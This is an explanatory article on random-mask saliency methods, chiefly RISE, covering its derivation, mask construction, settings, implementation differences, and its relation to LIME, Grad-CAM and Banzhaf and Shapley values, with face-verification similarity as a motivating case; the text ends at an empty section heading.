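# Random-mask saliency maps: RISE and the explanation of similarity between two inputs

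## What does a saliency map show, and why hide parts of an input?

A saliency map is an array that scores each pixel or region of an input by its importance to a model's output. People usually view it as a heat map over a photograph, with warm colours on the most important parts. Random-mask methods produce these maps by hiding random parts of the image many times, recording how the output changes each time, and averaging the results. *RISE* (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation; Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) did this for image classifiers. Later researchers adapted the procedure to systems that compare two inputs, such as face recognition software, to explain why the system rated two photographs as similar.

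In both settings the map explains a single score, which is a probability for a classifier and a similarity or distance for a comparison.

### Scores, embeddings and thresholds

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each class it has learned. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used a network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, so each picture yields 1,000 probabilities, which add up to one. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the three highest probabilities for a photograph of a Labrador and an acoustic guitar: electric guitar 0.32, acoustic guitar 0.24 and Labrador 0.21. Any of these probabilities can serve as the score, and each has its own saliency map.

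A classifier can only name people from its training data, so it is no use at a border gate. The usual solution, described in *On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (2026), is to train a network to name the people in a large collection of labelled photographs, then ignore its final layer and keep the vector of numbers that the layer before it produces. This vector is the face's embedding. Any face has one, including a stranger's, and two photographs of the same person ideally get embeddings that lie close together. A network can also be trained directly to place matching images close together. In *How Far is Too Far?* (2026), Viotto, Samonek and colleagues trained theirs on triplets, each containing two images of the same person, car or digit and one image of a different one. The training applied a penalty unless the embeddings of the matching pair were closer together than those of the mismatched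 pair by a set margin. Their embeddings have 960 numbers each.

The common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Suppose three made-up embeddings are a = (3, 4), b = (4, 3) and c = (4, −3), all of length 5. The product a·b is 12 + 12 = 24, so the similarity of a and b is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. The product a·c is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity of a and c is 0. Doubling b to (8, 6) does not change its similarity to a, because only direction counts. Similarity ranges from −1 to 1, and cosine distance is one minus similarity, which gives 0.04 for a and b and 1 for a and c. Some systems use straight-line distance instead. For embeddings scaled to length one, the square of that distance equals 2 − 2 cos(a, b), so the two measures rank pairs identically (*ScoreShield*, 2026).

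A face verification system then compares this number with a threshold. It declares a match if the number is above the threshold, or below it if the number is a distance. From here on, "matching pair" means a pair that the system judges to show the same person, rightly or wrongly.

The threshold has no natural value and depends on the network and the purpose. On a standard set of face photographs, Viotto and colleagues chose the distance at which false matches (different people accepted as one) and false non-matches (one person rejected) were equally common, and got 1.20. By the formula above, that is a cosine similarity of only 0.28, far lower than a newcomer would expect "the same person" to require. A stricter threshold lets through fewer false matches but causes more false non-matches. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (Ahmed and Imtiaz, 2026) notes that many deployments tolerate false matches in only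 one in a hundred or one in a thousand comparisons of different people, or even fewer. *Rekognition face matching*, AWS's description of its commercial service, gives as examples a score of 95 out of 100 for identity checks and 80 for finding relatives in holiday videos.

A saliency map for such a system normally explains the similarity score, not whether it passes the threshold. If covering the nose lowers the similarity from 0.80 to 0.60, the nose mattered to the score, but the pair still matches at a threshold of 0.28.

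### What the model used, and what a person would mark

An "important" pixel can mean one that the model used to arrive at its score, or one that a person would call relevant to the label. These are often the same pixels, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. For example, a map that highlights the dog in a picture of a dog looks like a good map, even if the model used other pixels.

Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. A person asked to mark the car draws a box around it. A classifier may have learned that roads and cars go together, so the asphalt may add to its confidence that the image shows a car, as grass can for a cow. A map that highlights the asphalt is then correct about the model, although it scores badly against the person's box.

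Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it labeled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They showed 27 people ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and asked whether they trusted it. Ten did, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the participants saw explanations that marked the image regions behind the predictions, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The explanations helped because they marked different regions from the ones a person would have marked. The experimenters also knew in advance which cue the classifier used because they had planted it, but nobody knows this for an ordinary trained network.

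### Hiding as an experiment

One way to test whether a model used a region of an input is to remove that region and run the model again. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) counts 26 explanation methods based on this idea and traces it to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every circumstance but one and attributes the difference in outcome to that circumstance. Models suit this kind of experiment unusually well because the same network can process the same photograph thousands of times, with changes only to the pixels the experimenter chose.

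Hiding part of an image means replacing its pixels with something else, such as black, flat grey, a blur or noise, and the model responds to the replacement as well as to the loss of the original pixels. A heavily masked photograph is also off-distribution, meaning unlike the images the model was trained on.

The classic version is the sliding grey square of Zeiler and Fergus. It goes like this:

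1. Run the classifier on the untouched image and note the probability of the correct class.
2. Cover the top left corner with a grey square, run the classifier again and note the new probability.
3. Move the square along by a fixed step and repeat, row by row, until it has passed over the whole image.
4. Arrange the noted probabilities in a grid by the position of the square. A low value marks a region whose loss hurt the prediction.

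One of their photographs shows a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square covered the dog's face but not the ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply and "tennis ball" became the most probable class. Another photograph shows a car with lettering on it. The lettering produced the strongest response in one of the network's later layers, but the final probability depended most on a wheel. So a strong response inside the network does not establish that a region matters to the output, whereas hiding the region tests its effect on the output directly.

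The procedure is slow because it needs one run of the model for each position of the square. Fleuret notes in *Visualizing the processing in the input* that there would ideally be as many positions as pixels. That means 50,176 runs for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Moving the square eight pixels at a time reduces this to about 800.

A worse problem is that the square hides one place at a time. Suppose a photograph has a Pomeranian at each edge, A on the left and B on the right, and either dog is enough for the classifier. With invented numbers:

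| Dogs in view | Probability of "Pomeranian" |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 |
| A only | 0.9 |
| B only | 0.9 |
| neither | 0.1 |

The probability stays at 0.9 when the square covers dog A, and also when it covers dog B and A is visible again. The finished map is flat, so a reader would conclude that neither dog affected the prediction.

Suppose instead that independent coin tosses decide whether each dog is hidden, and we average the results over many tosses. When A is visible, the probability is always 0.9. When A is hidden, B is visible half the time, so the average is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5. Showing A therefore raises the average probability by 0.4, and by symmetry so does showing B. Showing a patch of lawn that the classifier ignores, also hidden by coin toss, changes the average by zero. Random combinations thus detect the effect of each dog, which the sliding square missed. But they don't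 show that the dogs are substitutes, because a classifier that went from 0.1 to 0.5 with one dog and to 0.9 with both would give each dog the same 0.4.

The same problem occurs with trained classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple text classifiers on book and DVD reviews, restricting them to at most ten words per review so that they knew which words each prediction depended on. They then tested how well different explainers could recover those words. For decision trees, their own method, LIME, which removes words in random combinations, recovered more than 90% of them. An explainer that removed words greedily, one at a time, did much worse, which they attributed to the fact that changing a single feature often doesn't change a tree's prediction.

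An image divided into only 49 squares has 1,176 pairs of squares that could be hidden. Testing every pair is feasible, but there are about 563 trillion possible combinations of squares in all, so the only practical option is to test a random sample of them.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, was an early method to apply random combinations to images. It first cuts the picture into superpixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels, using a standard segmentation algorithm. It then greys out random subsets of the superpixels, runs the classifier on each altered picture, and fits a simple linear model to the results. In that model every superpixel has a weight, and the predicted score is the sum of the weights of the superpixels left in view. The fit minimises

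$$\sum_i \pi(z_i)\,\bigl(f(z_i)-w\cdot z'_i\bigr)^2$$

where z_i is the i-th altered picture, f(z_i) the classifier's score for it, z'_i a list of ones and zeros recording which superpixels remain, and w the list of weights. The factor π(z_i) counts pictures close to the original more heavily. To keep the explanation readable, Ribeiro and colleagues limited it to a handful of superpixels, ten in their image examples. The weights are the explanation. For the Labrador photograph they singled out the fretboard as the reason for "electric guitar", which makes the mistake look reasonable.

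LIME's construction gives it two weaknesses. First, the segmentation depends on the picture's colours and not on the model, so a region that matters may straddle several superpixels or fill only a corner of one. Petsiuk and colleagues attribute LIME's inferior maps in their own comparisons to its superpixels. Second, a sum of weights cannot reproduce a score like the one in the table above, where the second dog adds nothing once the first is in view. RISE uses neither superpixels nor a fitted model. In Covert and colleagues' classification, the sliding square summarises a region by the effect of removing only that region, LIME summarises it by its weight in an additive model, and RISE summarises it by the average score when the region is included.

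### Black-box and white-box methods

All of these are black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. A white-box method also uses gradients or internal activations. A gradient is the rate at which the score changes as some quantity changes slightly. Neural-network training software computes gradients efficiently.

Grad-CAM is the white-box method that random-mask papers most often need as a point of comparison. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the last convolutional layer of a network, which consists of many small grids of activations, the feature maps, each responding to some pattern and still arranged like the image. For each feature map the method averages the gradient of the class score over all grid positions. That average is the map's weight. It then adds up the feature maps, multiplied by their weights, and sets negative totals to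 zero:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

Here y is the class score, A^k the k-th feature map, Z the number of positions in it and L the saliency map. L is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, and has to be enlarged to fit the picture. But computing it takes only one run of the network forwards and part of a run backwards. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, they found L very similar to a sliding-square map, which takes several orders of magnitude more computation.

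Even with full access to a convolutional network, there are two arguments for running it on thousands of masked inputs. The first is that a black-box method needs no rewriting when the architecture changes. LIME, for example, can explain a random forest, which has no convolutional layers and no useful gradients. The second is that hiding pixels measures how the output changes without them, whereas Grad-CAM infers importance from a linear approximation of the layers above the feature maps. Both kinds of map depend on assumptions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six explanation methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

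Often there is no choice but to hide parts of the input, because the model's internals are unavailable. The US standards institute NIST tests face recognition algorithms that their developers submit as compiled libraries. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports on 203 of them and describes the stored face templates as "entirely proprietary opaque binary data". NIST can run these algorithms on any photograph but has no access to their gradients or feature maps.

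Amazon's service gives its customers even less. AWS never returns the face vectors, only a similarity between 0 and 100 and some details about the position and quality of the faces. It advises customers with questions about a particular score to use those details to inspect the photographs. Anyone who wants a saliency map has to mask a photograph, submit it, record the similarity and repeat the process with another mask. According to AWS's technical reference, *CompareFaces*, the service by default reports a similarity only for faces that reach 80 and lists the others without one. The experimenter must first lower that threshold or lose the measurements in which the mask lowered the similarity most. Random masks also cover large portions of a face by design, and the service is not meant for faces with large portions covered by hair, hands or other objects.

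## How does RISE turn random masks into a saliency map?

RISE multiplies the image by a random mask, records the model's score for the masked image, and repeats this several thousand times with new masks. The saliency map is the average of the masks, weighted by their scores. A mask that leaves the important parts of the image visible gets a high score, so those parts end up with higher values in the map.

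### From a definition to a weighted sum

Petsiuk and colleagues begin with a definition of importance. Let I be the image and f the score, for example the probability of "goldfish". A random mask M has the value 1 at each pixel it keeps and 0 at each pixel it hides, and I ⊙ M is the image multiplied by the mask, pixel by pixel. The importance of a pixel λ is the expected score given that the mask keeps λ:

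$$S(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(I\odot M)\mid M(\lambda)=1\bigr]$$

The saliency of pixel λ is thus the average score over the masks that leave λ visible. Computing this directly would require a separate average for each of the 50,176 pixels, each over a different set of masks. A few lines of algebra turn these averages into one sum that can be computed for all the pixels together.

An expected value is a sum over the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The outcomes here are the individual masks m:

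$$S(\lambda)=\sum_m f(I\odot m)\,P\bigl[M=m\mid M(\lambda)=1\bigr]$$

A conditional probability is the probability of both events together divided by the probability of the condition. The condition is the same for every m, so it can move outside the sum:

$$S(\lambda)=\frac{1}{P[M(\lambda)=1]}\sum_m f(I\odot m)\,P\bigl[M=m,\ M(\lambda)=1\bigr]$$

The joint probability inside the sum has only two possible values. If m hides λ, the mask cannot both be m and keep λ, so the probability is zero. If m keeps λ, the second requirement adds nothing and the probability is just P[M = m]. Since m(λ) is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, the product m(λ)P[M = m] is right for both:

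$$S(\lambda)=\frac{1}{P[M(\lambda)=1]}\sum_m f(I\odot m)\,m(\lambda)\,P[M=m]$$

Finally, the expected value of a quantity that can only be 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, so P[M(λ) = 1] equals E[M(λ)]. The pixel λ now matters only as a position in the mask, and the formula holds for the whole map at once:

$$S=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_m f(I\odot m)\; m\; P[M=m]$$

Each m here is an array the size of the image, and its score is one number that multiplies the whole array.

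There are far too many masks to sum over, so RISE estimates the sum by Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing N masks at random and averaging. Likely masks turn up more often in the draw, so the factor P[M = m] is no longer needed:

$$S(\lambda)\approx\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

Dividing by E[M(λ)] corrects for how often a pixel is visible. If half of the masks keep a pixel, its total includes scores from only about N/2 runs, so dividing by N alone would give half of its average score. When every pixel has the same keep probability p, the correction is the same everywhere and doesn't affect the ranking of the pixels, so Sarpong and Commey write the formula with p in place of the expected mask. But if some pixels were visible more often than others, an uncorrected map would show them as more important for that reason alone.

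The masks do not depend on the scores, so a user with enough hardware can process all N masked images at the same time. The masks also do not depend on the class, and a classifier returns the probabilities of all its classes in each run, so the same N runs yield a map for every class.

### An example with three regions

Suppose an image consists of three regions, A, B and C, and p is 0.5. An invented classifier gives a score of 0.8 if A and B are both visible, 0.5 if A is visible without B, and 0.1 otherwise. Region C has no effect. There are eight possible masks, each with a probability of 1/8:

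| A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | kept | 0.8 |
| kept | kept | hidden | 0.8 |
| kept | hidden | kept | 0.5 |
| kept | hidden | hidden | 0.5 |
| hidden | kept | kept | 0.1 |
| hidden | kept | hidden | 0.1 |
| hidden | hidden | kept | 0.1 |
| hidden | hidden | hidden | 0.1 |

The importance of each region is the average score of the four masks that keep it:

- A: (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.65
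- B: (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.45
- C: (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.375

The weighted sum gives the same values. For A, the scores of the masks that keep it add up to 2.6, and dividing by E[M] × N = 0.5 × 8 = 4 gives 0.65.

The order is right, but C gets a value of 0.375 even though it has no effect, because RISE gives any region without an effect the average score over all the masks, here eight. The value that indicates an unimportant region is therefore this average rather than zero, and it varies from image to image. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues, 2020) reports one RISE map with values from 0.016 to 0.023 and another with values from 0.375 to 0.550.

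Readers of heat maps rarely notice this, because plotting software usually stretches the colours from the lowest value to the highest. In the example, C would get the coldest colour and A the hottest, with B about a quarter of the way up. Stretching also gives a map with almost no variation the same full range of colours as one with a lot, so a hot colour shows only that a spot's value is high relative to the rest of the same map.

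In practice RISE draws its masks at random, which adds sampling error. Four draws in the example might be the first two and last two masks in the table, which would give both A and B a value of 0.8.

### Making the masks

The definition works with any random masks. The simplest kind would keep or hide each pixel with equal probability, but Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons against this. First, small changes in pixel values can greatly alter a network's score, as in adversarial attacks, and a per-pixel mask makes such changes across the whole image. Second, a 224 by 224 pixel image has 2 to the power of 50,176 possible masks, and a larger space of masks needs more samples for a good estimate. Per-pixel masks would also be poor at telling regions apart, since nearly every mask would leave about half of every object visible.

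RISE makes its masks from a small grid instead:

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the nearest cells.
3. Cut a piece of 224 by 224 pixels out of the enlarged grid, starting at a random offset of up to 32 pixels in each direction.

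For a grid of h by w cells and an image of H by W pixels, RISE divides H by h and W by w and rounds down to get the cell size. It then enlarges the grid to one cell more than the image needs in each direction, which leaves room for the random offset. With 7 cells along a side of 224 pixels, the cell size is 224/7 = 32 pixels and the enlarged grid measures 8 × 32 = 256 pixels along that side.

The small grid solves both problems of per-pixel masks. It hides the image in patches big enough to cover an eye or a wheel, and its 49 cells allow far fewer patterns. But it also limits the map's resolution. Seven cells stretched over 256 pixels are each about 37 pixels wide, so the finished map cannot show detail much finer than that, even though it has a value for every pixel. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for microscope images of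 tissue, lists this limit among RISE's drawbacks and adds that the random patches may not correspond to realistic regions of tissue.

Bilinear interpolation makes the transition between a kept cell and a hidden one gradual. Enlarging the cells without it would leave squares with hard edges, and a classifier may treat an edge as evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues describe this problem when discussing their tests of saliency maps, where an oval patch of a photograph on a plain background could be mistaken for a balloon. The gradual transitions also make the finished map smooth.

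The ramps complicate the definition. Pixels on a ramp have mask values such as 0.3 or 0.7, so they are partly visible, and the formula no longer computes exactly "the expected score given that the mask keeps λ". Covert and colleagues note that RISE is the mean prediction with a pixel included only if the enlargement step is ignored. With that step, the result is a weighted average in which each run counts towards a pixel in proportion to how visible the pixel was. The derivation above is exact for binary masks and a close approximation for the masks RISE uses.

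Petsiuk and colleagues use the random offset "to allow more flexible masking". *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) shows that without it, the cell borders fall in the same places in every mask and the grid shows up in the saliency map. Its lines remain detectable even when the masks are blurred. An object that straddles a border would also be cut at the same place in every mask, and the offset reduces this problem too.

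Petsiuk and colleagues describe hiding as dimming pixels to zero, which in RISE can mean grey rather than black. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) point out in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* that RISE applies the mask after the usual preprocessing. For the network they tested, preprocessing subtracts a mean colour from every pixel, so a zero at that stage represents the mean colour, a dull grey. They also found that replacing this grey with black, white or a blurred copy of the photograph can change the map completely.

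Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process each patch as a unit called a token. A variant of RISE for these models, Transformer Input Sampling, needs no fill colour. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, it draws random subsets of the tokens instead of masking pixels, and this locates important patches better.

### The algorithm in full

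In pseudocode, for a 224 by 224 image and a 7 by 7 grid:

```
inputs: score function f, preprocessed image I,
        number of masks N, keep probability p

S = 224 x 224 array of zeros
repeat N times:
    G = 7 x 7 grid, each cell 1 with probability p, otherwise 0
    U = G enlarged to 256 x 256 by bilinear interpolation
    dx, dy = two random whole numbers from 0 to 32
    M = the 224 x 224 piece of U that starts at (dx, dy)
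    score = f(I * M)          # one run of the model
    S = S + score * M
return S / (p * N)
```

The line that runs the model takes almost all of the computing time. The other lines are a few array operations, which is one reason RISE is easy to reimplement.

Published implementations differ in small ways that can affect results. Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.rise* divides by N but omits p, so with p = 0.5 its values are half those in the formula, though their ranking is the same. It also converts the model's raw output for each class separately into a score between 0 and 1, without making the scores add up to one. For a network whose class probabilities normally sum to one, this changes the score and may change the map. The documentation describes p as the probability that a cell is set to 0, but the code sets the cell to 1 with probability p. This makes no difference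 at the default of 0.5, but a user who sets p to 0.1 to hide a tenth of the image will hide nine tenths of it instead.

### The settings

Petsiuk and colleagues used the 7 by 7 grid, images of 224 by 224 pixels and p = 0.5 throughout. They drew 4,000 masks per image for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, two widely used classifiers with 16 and 50 layers. They chose the mask counts empirically and, as Brunke and colleagues remark, did not explain their choice of settings. For comparison, they also tested a sliding square of 64 by 64 pixels that moved eight pixels at a time. The square has 441 positions, so RISE takes about 18 times as many runs for ResNet50.

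With p = 0.5 a mask keeps 24.5 of the 49 cells on average, and about 95% of masks keep between 18 and 31. If p is close to 1, nearly everything stays visible and the score hardly moves. If p is close to 0, there is often too little left to recognise. Either way the masks get similar scores and reveal little about where the important regions are. In the extreme case a mask keeps every cell or none and carries no information at all. The chance of this is

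$$P_U=p^{\,s^2}+(1-p)^{\,s^2}$$

for a grid of s by s cells, as Sakowicz calculates. With a 3 by 3 grid and p = 0.1, 38% of the masks hide the entire image. With RISE's own settings the chance of a useless mask is about 1 in 280 trillion, so the problem only concerns people who move far away from them. Sakowicz's remedy is to check each grid and replace the empty and full ones.

The best p depends on the image and the model, so the explanation library DIANNA picks it automatically unless the user sets it. As DIANNA's *Source code for rise_image* shows, the program tries the nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 with 100 masks each, measures the spread of each class's scores, and picks the p with the largest spread for any class. This takes 900 extra runs of the model, almost as many as the 1,000 that DIANNA uses by default for the map itself. The class with the largest spread may not be the class the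 user wants to explain.

Grid size is a compromise between detail and noise. Sakowicz found that grids coarser than about 6 by 6 give maps that converge quickly and are accurate but blurry. Grids finer than 12 by 12 give noisy maps unless the user draws more than 10,000 masks. When p is low, a mask on a fine grid will also seldom keep all the cells that cover an object, so the whole object seldom appears in the model's input.

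Later studies have mostly used values close to the original ones. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses 4,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid for two collections of industrial inspection images. It uses RISE as a control because RISE works the same way on every network. If a method built for one architecture does better than RISE, the advantage must come from the method's fit to that architecture.

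### Sheep, cows and birds

The opening example in Petsiuk and colleagues' paper is a photograph of several sheep, one of them black. ResNet50 assigns it a probability of 26% for "sheep" and 17% for "cow". We can't tell from these probabilities alone whether every animal slightly raises the "cow" score or the network misclassifies one of them as a cow. The RISE map for "sheep" highlights the white sheep, and the map for "cow" highlights the black one.

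A second photograph shows two birds, and the same network gives it 100% for "bird" and 39% for "person". These scores add up to more than 100%, so this version of the network must score each class separately. The map for "person" shows that most of the evidence comes from the bird on the left.

Both examples use RISE to investigate a mistake, which is probably where such maps are most useful. When a classifier correctly labels a goldfish and the map highlights the goldfish, the reader learns little they would not have guessed. The cow map narrows an error down to one animal but does not explain the error. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Hiding the black sheep removes its colour, outline and texture together, so the map would look the same whether the network had reacted to the animal's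 colour or its shape.

Hatakeyama and colleagues built a version of RISE that partly separates the effect of colour from that of other features. It covers each hidden cell with a colour picked at random from a fixed set, instead of a single neutral fill. It then makes one map per colour, from the difference between the average score when a pixel has that colour and the average score when it is unmasked. For a photograph of a stop sign, the maps show that red around the edge of the sign contributes strongly to the classification and other colours less. The ordinary RISE map of the same photograph marks the area around the word "STOP" but contains no information about its colour.

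### Single words of a caption

Since RISE only requires a number for each masked image, the model does not have to be a classifier. Petsiuk and colleagues also applied it to a program that writes captions. Such a program builds a sentence one word at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every word that could come next, given the image and the words so far. That probability can serve as the score:

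$$f(I,s,w_k)=P\bigl[w_k\mid I,\,w_1,\dots,w_{k-1}\bigr]$$

where s is the sentence so far, w₁ to w_{k−1}, and w_k is the word to be explained. The procedure keeps the sentence fixed, masks the image, notes the probability of w_k and weights the mask by it, exactly as before.

One example is a street scene that the program captioned "A horse and carriage on a city street." One map is for "horse", as the word following "A", and another is for "carriage", as the word following "A horse and". The caption does not have to come from the program. A third map uses the chosen word "white" as the beginning of a caption and shows which parts of the photograph made that word more likely.

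This demonstration uses one photograph and does not measure whether the maps are right. The preceding words also complicate the maps in a way that does not arise with classifiers. After "A horse and", the word "carriage" may be fairly likely whatever the picture shows, because of the patterns of English the program has learned. RISE masks only the image, so the part of the probability that comes from the preceding words raises the whole map evenly, like the 0.375 of region C, and does not appear as a cause. A pale or blotchy map for a word can therefore mean that the sentence made the word likely more than the photograph did.

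### Noisy maps

Petsiuk and colleagues' appendix includes failure cases in which RISE picks out the more important features but also leaves patches of saliency scattered over the background. They attribute this noise partly to the Monte Carlo approximation, which uses only a small sample of the possible masks, and report that it occurs especially when objects in the picture vary in size. The grid has only one cell size, which may suit a large dog but be far too coarse for the ball next to it.

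Using more masks reduces sampling noise. In *GeoXplain* (2026), which applies RISE to weather forecasting models, maps from two independent sets of masks had an average correlation of about 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024.

Noise in a saliency map can look the same as a real finding. If the map for "car" has a warm spot on the road, the classifier may be using the road, or a few masks that showed that stretch of road may by chance have shown most of the car as well. Running RISE again with new masks helps distinguish the two. A spot that moves or vanishes came from the random choice of masks, but one that stays could still be a reaction to the grey fill, which is the same in both runs.

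## What quantity does RISE estimate, and how many masks does it need?

If RISE ran every possible mask, its map would have no sampling noise. Each region's value would then be the average score over all the masks that keep it, which Covert and colleagues call the mean when included. This average combines the region's own effect with the general level of the score, which is why region C in the earlier example got 0.375 despite having no effect on the score. Separating the two shows what RISE measures and explains much of the noise in its maps.

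### The effect of a single region

Let m be the mean score over all masks, m_keep the mean over the masks that keep a certain region, and m_hide the mean over those that hide it. A mask keeps the region with probability p, so

$$m=p\,m_{\text{keep}}+(1-p)\,m_{\text{hide}}$$

Subtracting this from m_keep, which is the RISE value, gives

$$m_{\text{keep}}-m=(1-p)\,(m_{\text{keep}}-m_{\text{hide}})$$

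So the RISE value minus the mean score is (1 − p) times the difference that the region makes to the average score. This holds for any masks that either keep or hide a region completely. But the difference is due to this region alone only if the masks hide each region independently. Otherwise another region might be visible more often when this one is, and its effect would be mixed in.

For the three-region example, with p = 0.5 and a mean score of 0.375:

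| Region | Mean score when kept (RISE value) | Mean score when hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |

A's value of 0.65 is the mean score plus half of 0.55.

At p = 0.5 every combination of the other regions is equally likely, and the difference is then a known quantity from cooperative game theory, the Banzhaf value. Game theorists developed it to measure the power of voters, by counting how often a voter's joining a group changes the result. With u(S) for the score when only the regions in the set S are visible, and d regions in all, the Banzhaf value of region i is

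$$\psi_i=\frac{1}{2^{d-1}}\sum_{S\not\ni i}\bigl(u(S\cup\{i\})-u(S)\bigr)$$

Covert and colleagues described RISE as a modified Banzhaf value that leaves out the sets without region i. Subtracting the mean score restores those sets, because the mean includes them.

The difference also depends on the keep probability p, which determines how much of the rest of the image is visible when the region is shown. In the photograph with two Pomeranians, showing one dog raises the score by 0.8 if the other is hidden and by nothing if it is visible, so each dog's difference is 0.8(1 − p). That is 0.4 at p = 0.5 and 0.08 at p = 0.9. As p approaches 1, the difference approaches the effect of removing the region from an otherwise whole picture, which is what the sliding square measures. As p approaches 0, it approaches the effect of showing the region on its own.

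### Shapley values and LIME weights

The Shapley value, which the popular explanation method SHAP estimates, averages the same changes in score with different weights:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{S\not\ni i}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl(u(S\cup\{i\})-u(S)\bigr)$$

Both the Shapley and Banzhaf values average a cell's effect over sets of other cells. The Banzhaf value weights every set equally, whereas the Shapley value gives each set size the same total weight. On a grid of 49 cells, the other 48 can appear in about 281 trillion combinations, only one of which shows them all. The effect of hiding a single cell from the full picture therefore has a weight of 1/49 in the Shapley value but almost none in the Banzhaf value, which mostly reflects pictures with about half the cells hidden.

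In the three-region example, the Banzhaf and Shapley values are identical because only two regions have any effect. They diverge when three or more regions interact. Suppose the photograph contains three Pomeranians, and the score is 0.9 if at least one is visible and 0.1 if none is. A dog changes the score only if the other two are hidden, which happens a quarter of the time, so its Banzhaf value is 0.8/4 = 0.2. Its Shapley value is 0.8/3, or about 0.27. With ten dogs, the Banzhaf value is 0.0016 and the Shapley value is 0.08. RISE at p = 0.5 can therefore miss evidence that occurs many times in a picture, such as each fish in a shoal, because a random mask nearly always leaves some of it visible.

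The Shapley values of all regions add up to the difference between the score of the whole picture and that of the fully hidden one, which is 0.8 here, while the Banzhaf values of the three dogs add up to only 0.6. Covert and colleagues consider the Shapley value the most complete summary because of this property, although they allow that the better choice may depend on the use. When two regions are merged, the Banzhaf value of the merged region is the sum of their separate values. Two of the three dogs, always shown or hidden together, therefore have a Banzhaf value of 0.4.

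Covert and colleagues show that LIME's weights are the Banzhaf values if LIME counts all altered pictures equally and fits its linear model without any penalty or limit on the number of regions. Another way of weighting the pictures produces the Shapley values. With LIME's usual settings, the weights equal neither the Banzhaf nor the Shapley values.

The linear fit also makes visible what these summaries leave out. For the three regions the equally weighted fit is

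$$0.025+0.55A+0.15B+0\,C$$

where a letter is 1 if the region is visible and 0 if not. It predicts 0.725 for A and B together, but the classifier gives 0.8. For A alone it predicts 0.575, but the classifier gives 0.5. The errors come from the interaction between A and B, the part of the score that depends on both jointly: B adds 0.3 when A is visible and nothing when A is hidden. At p = 0.5 the RISE values minus the mean are exactly half these weights, so they omit the interaction too.

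### Soft masks and the grey fill

RISE's own masks have gradual transitions, and neighbouring pixels in them usually get similar values. A more general formula covers this case:

$$S(\lambda)-m=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(f(I\odot M),\,M(\lambda)\bigr)}{\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]}$$

The covariance measures how much the score and the visibility of pixel λ vary together. For independent binary masks, the formula reduces to the one above. For RISE's masks, a pixel's value also includes the effects of its neighbours, because two pixels can share a grid cell if they are less than two cell widths apart (about 73 pixels in the standard setting). A patch of lawn next to a dog therefore gets a raised value even if the lawn has no effect on the score. If the score were a sum of pixel effects, the map would be a blurred copy of those effects. The Banzhaf interpretation is therefore only approximate,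 and it fits patches of the image better than single pixels.

Hiding each pixel independently would restore the exact interpretation but make the maps useless. In *RELAX*, an adaptation of RISE to embeddings, Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021) tried such masks on an example photograph, and the resulting map explained nothing. They attribute this to the masks' lack of spatial structure.

The fill also matters, because u(S) is the score of a picture whose other regions are grey. RISE therefore estimates how much a patch contributes to the score of a half-grey picture. Sarpong and Commey contrast this definition of u(S) with a conditional one, which averages the model's output over plausible contents of the hidden parts, given the visible ones. Covert and colleagues prove that only the conditional definition is consistent with both the model and the distribution of its data. Replacing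 hidden features with their mean approximates the conditional definition if the features are independent and the model is linear, but features in photographs are not independent and neural networks are not linear.

### Noise from a constant score

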